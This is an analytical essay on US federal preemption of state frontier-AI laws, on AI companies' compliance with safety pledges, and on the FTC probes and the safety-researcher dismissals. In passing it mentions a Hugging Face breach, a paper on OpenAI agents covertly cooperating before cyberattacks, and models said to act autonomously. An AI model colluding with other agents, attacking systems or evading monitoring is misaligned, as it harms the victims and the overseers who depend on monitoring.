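American politicians call a federal minimum a "floor" and a standard that states can't exceed a "ceiling". In the example, a ceiling makes things better in forty-nine states and worse in one, so its effect on the norm depends on how strict it is and which state laws it displaces. Floors are familiar in children's safety. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn included in her AI proposals, would let states go beyond the federal rules, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

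### The moratorium that failed

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the moratorium would have replaced every state AI law, except generally applicable ones, with "essentially nothing".

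The moratorium would have blocked the three state frontier laws, none of which had yet been enacted. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Only one senator voted to keep the provision, so most of those who favoured overriding the states must have voted to remove it. A year later one of them, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a new bill to override state laws.

### Trump's executive order and its limits

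In November 2025 Trump declared that the country must have a single federal standard instead of fifty state regimes (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December he signed an executive order to pursue it. A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

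A week later, Blackburn proposed to write the order into law. In her office's announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she contrasted Trump's call for federal standards with "AI amnesty", so even some supporters of preemption were distancing themselves from a ban on state laws with no federal replacement.

The White House published its own recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, which the National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The White House wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, with no new federal body to write AI rules. It also wanted national security agencies to be able to evaluate advanced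 models, but that alone would not require developers to do anything. For frontier safety, the recommendations were therefore closer to a moratorium than to a national standard.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement. In the statement, the FTC argued that federal law might already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has fought each of these moves, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Courts would decide whether the FTC's theory is right, because an agency's statement about what a law means does not bind judges.

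Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI act by then. The act dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, and xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder version, which EPIC complained dropped important safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit can evidently put pressure on a state before it is decided, although the timing doesn't prove that these two caused the change. Governors elsewhere had vetoed or derailed broad AI bills without being sued, as Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

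Levy also found that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills. Some of these bills covered what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe. The order may have discouraged the broadest laws, but it did not stop these catastrophe-prevention laws, which are the closest to the safety norm.

### A trade between a Republican and a Democrat

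The first serious proposal to replace the state duties with federal ones came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Bullock reports that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

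The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Licensed outside bodies would check whether the companies' safety measures were adequate. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

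People disagreed about what that phrase covered. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave state frontier laws alone. Bullock said that he and many others in AI safety would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subject. But he thought a court would probably read the phrase more broadly. Trahan's office had also said that the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, neither of which is about catastrophic risk.

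Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft disastrous. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one.

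Bullock opposed the draft as written, but he made the best case for a federal system. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but the developers pay the auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors would therefore tend to compete to give developers the least trouble. California can't do much about an uninformative framework either. Bullock says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document. The Department of Commerce could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks, but Bullock was not confident that it would, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

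### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier parts of the draft and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
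| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside verifier assess continually whether the risk is acceptable |

The new test for a large developer covers well-funded laboratories that have only just begun making sales, which the June draft's revenue test would have left out.

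The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

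This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The provision looks like a response to 12 June, when the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in effect forcing the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the decision might have been justified but had given Anthropic no due process. The bill would give developers a hearing and a route to court.

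The verifiers would have unusual legal protection. The bill's text, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let people harmed in a catastrophe sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. In Illinois, according to Bullock, the uncertain prospect of such lawsuits is the main deterrent to companies hiring an auditor who approves everything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threat of losing their licences would have to keep verifiers honest, which requires a regulator willing to revoke them.

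Obernolte and Trahan also narrowed the preemption to three areas tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas, but they could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. This was close to the one-to-one trade Bullock had asked for, and he called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement that Trahan's office included in *What They’re Saying*. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, also endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock and Public Knowledge had not changed their aims in seven weeks, so they had probably objected mainly to the breadth of the preemption rather than to federal rules as such.

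The text still has problems. It doesn't define "new", so a court would have to decide whether the word covers existing laws, although Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three state frontier laws. The text also no longer includes the three-year limit. And the preemption covers any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would therefore work like a moratorium for a company with a smaller but dangerous biology model, because states couldn't require the company to disclose how it manages catastrophic risk and the Act itself wouldn't.

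Timing could open another gap, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum standards for frameworks and licensing rules for verifiers, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) welcomed the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

State attorneys general could help enforce the new duties, but with less independence than they have under their own laws. Under the verification rules, a state could not sue a company over a violation while the US attorney general had a case pending over the same violation, and any case the state had already begun would pause until the federal one ended. This would avoid double prosecution, but it would also let a lenient administration take over a case that a state wanted to pursue harder.

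### From a ceiling towards a floor

None of this has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections.

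The Senate was working on a proposal that might go further than the House bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposal, based on a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill and had not published a text. They still disagreed over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

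On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan changed her position on state laws. A new summary from her office calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so they will choose which bills get a vote there. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would still need to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature. Obernolte may also object to floor preemption, since he had wanted a single national rule from the bargain.

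A federal floor, unlike a ceiling, requires someone to decide whether a state law is more protective. If a state required incident reports sooner than federal law but with less detail, the state and a company could plausibly disagree about whether the state's rule was stronger. A requirement to publish the results of weapons tests would inform the public but might also help attackers. Without a named agency to decide such cases, the courts would take several years to resolve them, and companies would not know which rule to follow in the meantime.

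As of December 2026, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a set of recommendations and a proposed agency statement. But Congress has not passed a statute that overrides them, and the state frontier laws still stand.

### Who wanted what

Before Congress took up preemption, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal policy to displace state rules on frontier models, in submissions to the White House in March 2025. But that June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was far too long for such a fast-moving technology, and called for a federal transparency standard instead.

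The disagreement carried over into election spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and favours a national framework over state laws. Meta set up its own committees that year to influence state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and that Carson helped to found. The companies opposed to state rules began with more money, but these sums predate most of the midterm campaign and don't show what each side eventually spent.

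A company that funds a campaign against state laws may want no rules, weak national rules, or a single set of rules. Its position on a specific federal bill is better evidence of which it wants. The supporters Trahan's office quoted in July were advocacy groups, think tanks and would-be verifiers, and none was a frontier developer. This is only weak evidence of the companies' views, because a politician promoting a bill to regulate an industry has good reasons to quote supporters from outside it.

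### Is the patchwork a real burden?

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would be costly and confusing. They are partly right. A developer would have to track legislation in every state, file similar reports in different formats and pay lawyers to work out where definitions differ. Audits could also be expensive. If ten states each required their own audit, at $2 million per audit per year (an invented price), the $20 million total would be about 6% of yearly AI spending for the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's large tier and 0.6% for the smallest in the very large tier.

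But rules can overlap without conflicting. A company that has to report within 3 days in one state and 15 in another can report within 3 days to both. The laws would conflict if, for instance, one state required developers to publish certain test results and another required them to keep the results secret. Bullock describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so the frontier laws are unlikely to conflict like this at present. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for laws on hiring, chatbots or watermarks, where states have tried many different approaches.

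A more serious objection is that state rules can be undemocratic. Developers train one model for the whole country, so a strict California rule on training affects people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Obernolte and Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks also cross state lines. Both facts are good reasons for Congress to act, but not for it to stop the states from acting while it does nothing.

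Wanting a uniform rule also doesn't settle how strict it should be. A moratorium, a lenient national standard and a demanding one would all end the patchwork of state laws. A federal minimum would not, since states could still add to it, so some of the cost of complying with different laws would remain. Congress could lower that cost by setting the format and timing of reports nationally while letting states add substantive requirements. It could also bring back the time limit from the June draft, so that states could act again if the federal rules fell behind the technology.

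### When preemption attacks the norm

Preemption is mainly a dispute about which government may regulate developers, and that question doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between applicatory and validity contestation. Someone can strongly support safety testing and still think it is a federal matter. Asking what would be left of the norm if a proposal succeeded, as Lesch and colleagues do with the torture memos, is more useful here than relying on the vocabulary of the debate.

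If the moratorium had succeeded, developers would have had no legal duty in the United States to assess their models, disclose the results or hold back, because Congress had no such rules of its own. The moratorium was formally temporary, but it would have lasted ten years, and the oldest safety framework was less than two years old. The moratorium therefore contested the norm's validity as a legal duty but left the voluntary norm untouched, and a supporter could consistently have urged companies to keep their promises. On frontier safety, the White House recommendations of March 2026 belong in the same category.

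In the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Obernolte and Trahan accept that developers should assess and disclose risks, and would require the largest ones to prove to outsiders that they do. In Stimmer's terms, they share the frame of those defending state laws, that developers must control catastrophic risk, but dispute the claim about who should enforce this. A year earlier, Obernolte had backed a plan with no federal duties. His move to sponsoring audits and emergency orders is one of the clearer signs that the norm has gained support in Congress.

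The bill follows the duty to hold back less closely. Under the Seoul text, developers are to stop at a fixed limit on risk, whereas verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people would cause a million deaths on average, so it could pass if it was expected to save two million lives. A company whose own threshold was a 0.1% chance of such a disaster would have to hold the same model back. The emergency orders wouldn't close this gap, because they require a present or impending risk and the duty to hold back applies earlier.

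Anyone who mainly wants uniform rules should accept a national rule as strict as the strictest state's, so a person who refuses one is objecting to the rule itself. The Senate draft could be a useful test of these motives, because it would override state laws and also create a power to block releases, which none of the three state laws is known for. Companies that have asked for one national standard would then have to decide whether to support this one.

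A strict federal standard could also weaken after it passed. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies it covers. The official would have to keep them low enough to cover developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, but an administration that considered such risks speculative might decide that few companies qualified. With the state laws displaced, the national standard would then work much like a moratorium, without Congress having voted for one. If the federal standard were a floor instead, the state laws would still apply.

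## Compliance with commitments and responses to breaches

Even when a state law backs a safety framework, someone has to notice a breach and object to it. These reactions matter more for commitments that no law covers. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann are right, the safety norm can survive a breach if people condemn it, but not repeated breaches that nobody objects to.

### How companies kept their 2023 pledges

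The most detailed study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a passage from the original text, and checked sixteen companies against them. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

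The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The leading developers may have taken the pledges more seriously, or the pledges may have described what they already did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the business practices of the first signatories better.

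All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every area of risk in the pledge, and only those two had agreements to share safety information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other figures.

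A company that scored zero on securing its model weights may still have protected them. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and the details could help a thief. The scoring was generous in other areas. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

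The scores therefore measure how much evidence of compliance outsiders have. They can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. They also don't measure restraint, which none of the eight commitments required.

### Less openness, by a stricter measure

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of openness about their models, their business practices and the effects of their products. The thirteen companies scored in December 2025 averaged 41 points, compared with averages of 58 a year earlier and 37 in 2023.

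The retreat was smaller than the 17-point drop suggests. The researchers had added indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 points each, Alibaba 26 and DeepSeek 32. Without these four, the average would have been about 50.

Rankings are a better guide, because the same new indicators applied to every company. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. Disclosure therefore declined at two of the most important developers, but not at every company.

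Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of those the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report on their own transparency, but in 2025 only 30% did. The stricter indicators may have discouraged some companies. Refusal to take part is a poor indicator of how much a company discloses, since Anthropic did not prepare a report and still came second among the six. Much of the index also concerns training data and other matters outside the safety norm.

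### The 2026 Safety Index

On 7 July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from safety protocols. The review was almost certainly the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which made the same finding and was in the news that day.

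For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June. They worked mainly from public documents, supplemented by a survey that five of the companies answered. They chose how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The table shows their grades beside the scores from the White House study, with a dash for any company that had not signed the White House pledges.

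| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, framework only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | – | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | – | F | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer judged that DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Another comment was that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that DeepMind and Anthropic reverse course.

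The reviewers also criticised companies' testing. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The Hugging Face breach showed that such internal use can be dangerous.

The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers are prominent advocates with similar concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades. Small changes between editions also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute had added indicators on military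 use and safety incidents between editions.

The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Those comparisons show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have made their promises weaker or more conditional. But weakening a promise is different from breaking it, and none of the three scorecards directly tests whether a company held back a model when its own rules required it. The evidence on that still comes from individual cases, such as OpenAI's partial pause on Astra and its disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

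### Few people keep watch

Outsiders can condemn only the breaches they know about, and small groups or single researchers have done much of the detection. The Midas Project raised the alarm over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Zhu found Meta's unrecorded edit by comparing old files. The Future of Life Institute mentions three other trackers that influenced its index. The nonprofit SaferAI updated its ratings of safety frameworks in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman runs the other two, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, by himself and last updated them in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

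Public attention to compliance has grown. Almost nobody seemed to check whether companies followed their policies after the Seoul summit, but two years later national radio covered the weakening of those policies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He saw the fact that more than half of them had answered as a sign of concern. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI, which got one of the failing grades, had just failed to respond for the first time since the first edition.

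### Departures and dismissals

Employees can see breaches that public documents don't reveal, but reporting them can be risky. Of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of those companies' policies.

Some employees have objected by leaving. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in protest at the conduct of the whole industry, and Bengio has urged safety researchers to leave the frontier companies for similar reasons. Both treat the companies' conduct as wrong, but neither objection depends on a particular change to a framework.

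OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is closer to a dispute about commitments. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on other outlets, the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

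OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

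Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, and the company might enforce the rule more eagerly because the work was inconvenient. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting real secrets or punishing candour.

The researchers judged OpenAI by its own promises. They urged it to honour its commitment to let independent safety monitors work inside the company and to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI denied having punished anyone for raising concerns and did not claim a right to do so. Publicly, the two sides agree that staff should be able to speak up, but disagree about what happened and why.

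The dismissals could still do lasting damage if they make employees more cautious. In their letter, the researchers warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. This is the researchers' impression, and they are a party to the dispute. If they are right, fewer people will report breaches, and OpenAI will be harder to hold to its commitments.

### Regulators and the break-ins

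The US Federal Trade Commission has responded mainly to incidents. It opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) quotes no charge against either company, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the agency had subpoenaed both to gather information about possible violations of consumer protection law.

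The FTC's subpoenas, dated 14 October, run to more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

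The request for marketing materials could connect the probe to the companies' commitments. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and to show deception it would compare what a company told the public with what it did. If a developer had advertised monitoring that it did not carry out, the agency might be able to penalise the broken promise even without an AI safety law.

The same approach would do little about weakened promises. A company that openly withdraws a commitment before acting against it has probably deceived nobody, so Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would be a poor target. A silent revision would be a better target because readers might keep relying on the old text. Lawyers might also advise companies to promise less and in vaguer terms, which would leave the agency with less to compare with their conduct.

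Other official reactions had similar causes. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action to investigate it and prevent a repeat. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, told all AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. Curi describes that order as a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They accuse the company of misleading users about the chatbot's safety, a complaint unrelated to catastrophic risk.

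These officials are reacting to harm or the threat of it, and would probably have done so if no company had ever published a safety framework. Their reactions are still some evidence for the norm, but weaker evidence than the complaints of watchdogs, who object to a broken commitment even when nobody gets hurt. Curi reports that the trade commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has echoed other officials in saying that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. That is the simplest form of the duty to hold back, and it comes from an administration whose vice president had mocked such caution the year before.

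### What a breach costs

Criticism may sway people who care about the norm for its own sake, but a company that cares only about its business will need a financial reason to comply. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by launching a model before its safeguards are ready, but would lose $1 billion in sales if customers found out (both figures are invented). If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is $100 million and the early launch is profitable. At 30%, the expected loss rises to $300 million, which exceeds the gain. Better monitoring can therefore prevent a breach even if the penalty stays the same.

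The developer can also rewrite the promise before the launch, which is cheaper than breaking it. If customers would withdraw only $100 million of business over a weaker policy, the launch is profitable even when every customer reads the new text. This would explain why companies revise their frameworks more readily than they openly defy them.

Real losses are hard to trace to a weakened commitment. Anthropic reported heavy losses from its dispute with the Pentagon, but it incurred them for keeping limits on military use.

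OpenAI and Anthropic still had access to investors after loosening their frameworks. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was pitching the offering eight months after dropping its pause commitment, on the same day that the demand for its executives' testimony arrived. The companies' continued fundraising doesn't show whether investors would have offered Anthropic more if it had kept the commitment, or less because a pause would have cost them money.

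The effect on staff is just as uncertain. Anthropic's reputation has attracted recruits, so a loss of trust could make hiring harder. A few public departures are not evidence about people who never applied, and employees who leave often have several reasons.

Legal consequences are easier to see, but they mostly follow the incidents and the alleged harm to users. The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex was the clearest attempt to have a developer legally penalised for breaking its framework, and California's attorney general would not confirm an investigation. Outside testing won't fill the gap by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that testers can't change companies' behaviour unless other rules back them up. She would require companies to fix the flaws that testers find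 and would set up channels for telling the relevant outsiders about failed tests. Until such measures exist, a developer that fails a test may suffer little more than bad publicity.

### How companies explain themselves

Developers accused of a breach have usually insisted that they complied. OpenAI cited ambiguous wording in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI claimed an exemption for its coding model, and Google pointed to earlier evaluations when it updated Deep Think. Whether or not these defenses are valid, the developers who made them conceded that there was a rule to follow. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that concession is a sign that the norm still exists.

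A developer's excuse for not following a norm can acknowledge the norm while narrowing what it requires. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other in 2026, and that DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. All three companies thus affirm that restraint may be necessary, but their terms currently require nothing of them.

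Mistral's defence departs further from the norm. The French company signed the Seoul commitments but has published no safety framework, and it came last in the Safety Index. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need because it publishes the weights, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is also risky.

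Mistral is proposing a partly different standard, in which developers open their models to scrutiny and customers take responsibility for much of the safety work. Mistral is right that outside researchers can examine an open model without asking permission. But openness doesn't replace a safety framework, and Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases. Mistral also can't recall weights that others have copied, so it has more reason than its closed competitors to test a model before releasing it.

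## New pledges and legal duties since 2025

Since 2025, developers have weakened many of their promises, but California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the safety norm into law. Developers have also signed new pledges, let in outside assessors and sometimes held models back. These changes are the strongest evidence against the view that the norm is simply declining.

### What the laws require

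*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, voluntary schemes and European rules. It finds four duties for developers in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing at least a version of it, assessing what their models could do, and taking measures against the risks. The leading companies had already promised roughly the same things.

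California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how the company assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, protects its model weights and manages models it uses only internally. The company must follow that framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

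New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its duties are similar, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must satisfy the act another way. Signatories agree to write a framework and to report on each model's risks to the European Commission's AI Office. According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation.

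| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act behind the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Optional | Expected, with exceptions |
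| Condition for stopping | None | None | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |

The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A developer that expected to gain $200 million from an early launch would have little financial reason to cancel it to avoid that fine, although several violations would cost more. In Europe, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, which is enough to outweigh the gain from such a launch.

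Companies also face private lawsuits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking a California computer fraud law, and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the models acted autonomously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that companies should stay liable for harm even when they have complied with AI legislation.

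### A company can comply with a weak framework

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own rules but does not set how strict those rules must be. Suppose one company promises to stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider additional measures" for such a model. If both then build one and continue training it, only the first has broken the law, provided the second considered some measures. The law therefore penalises the company that promised more, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less next time. By Bullock's account, xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones document, which shows how little a company has to publish.

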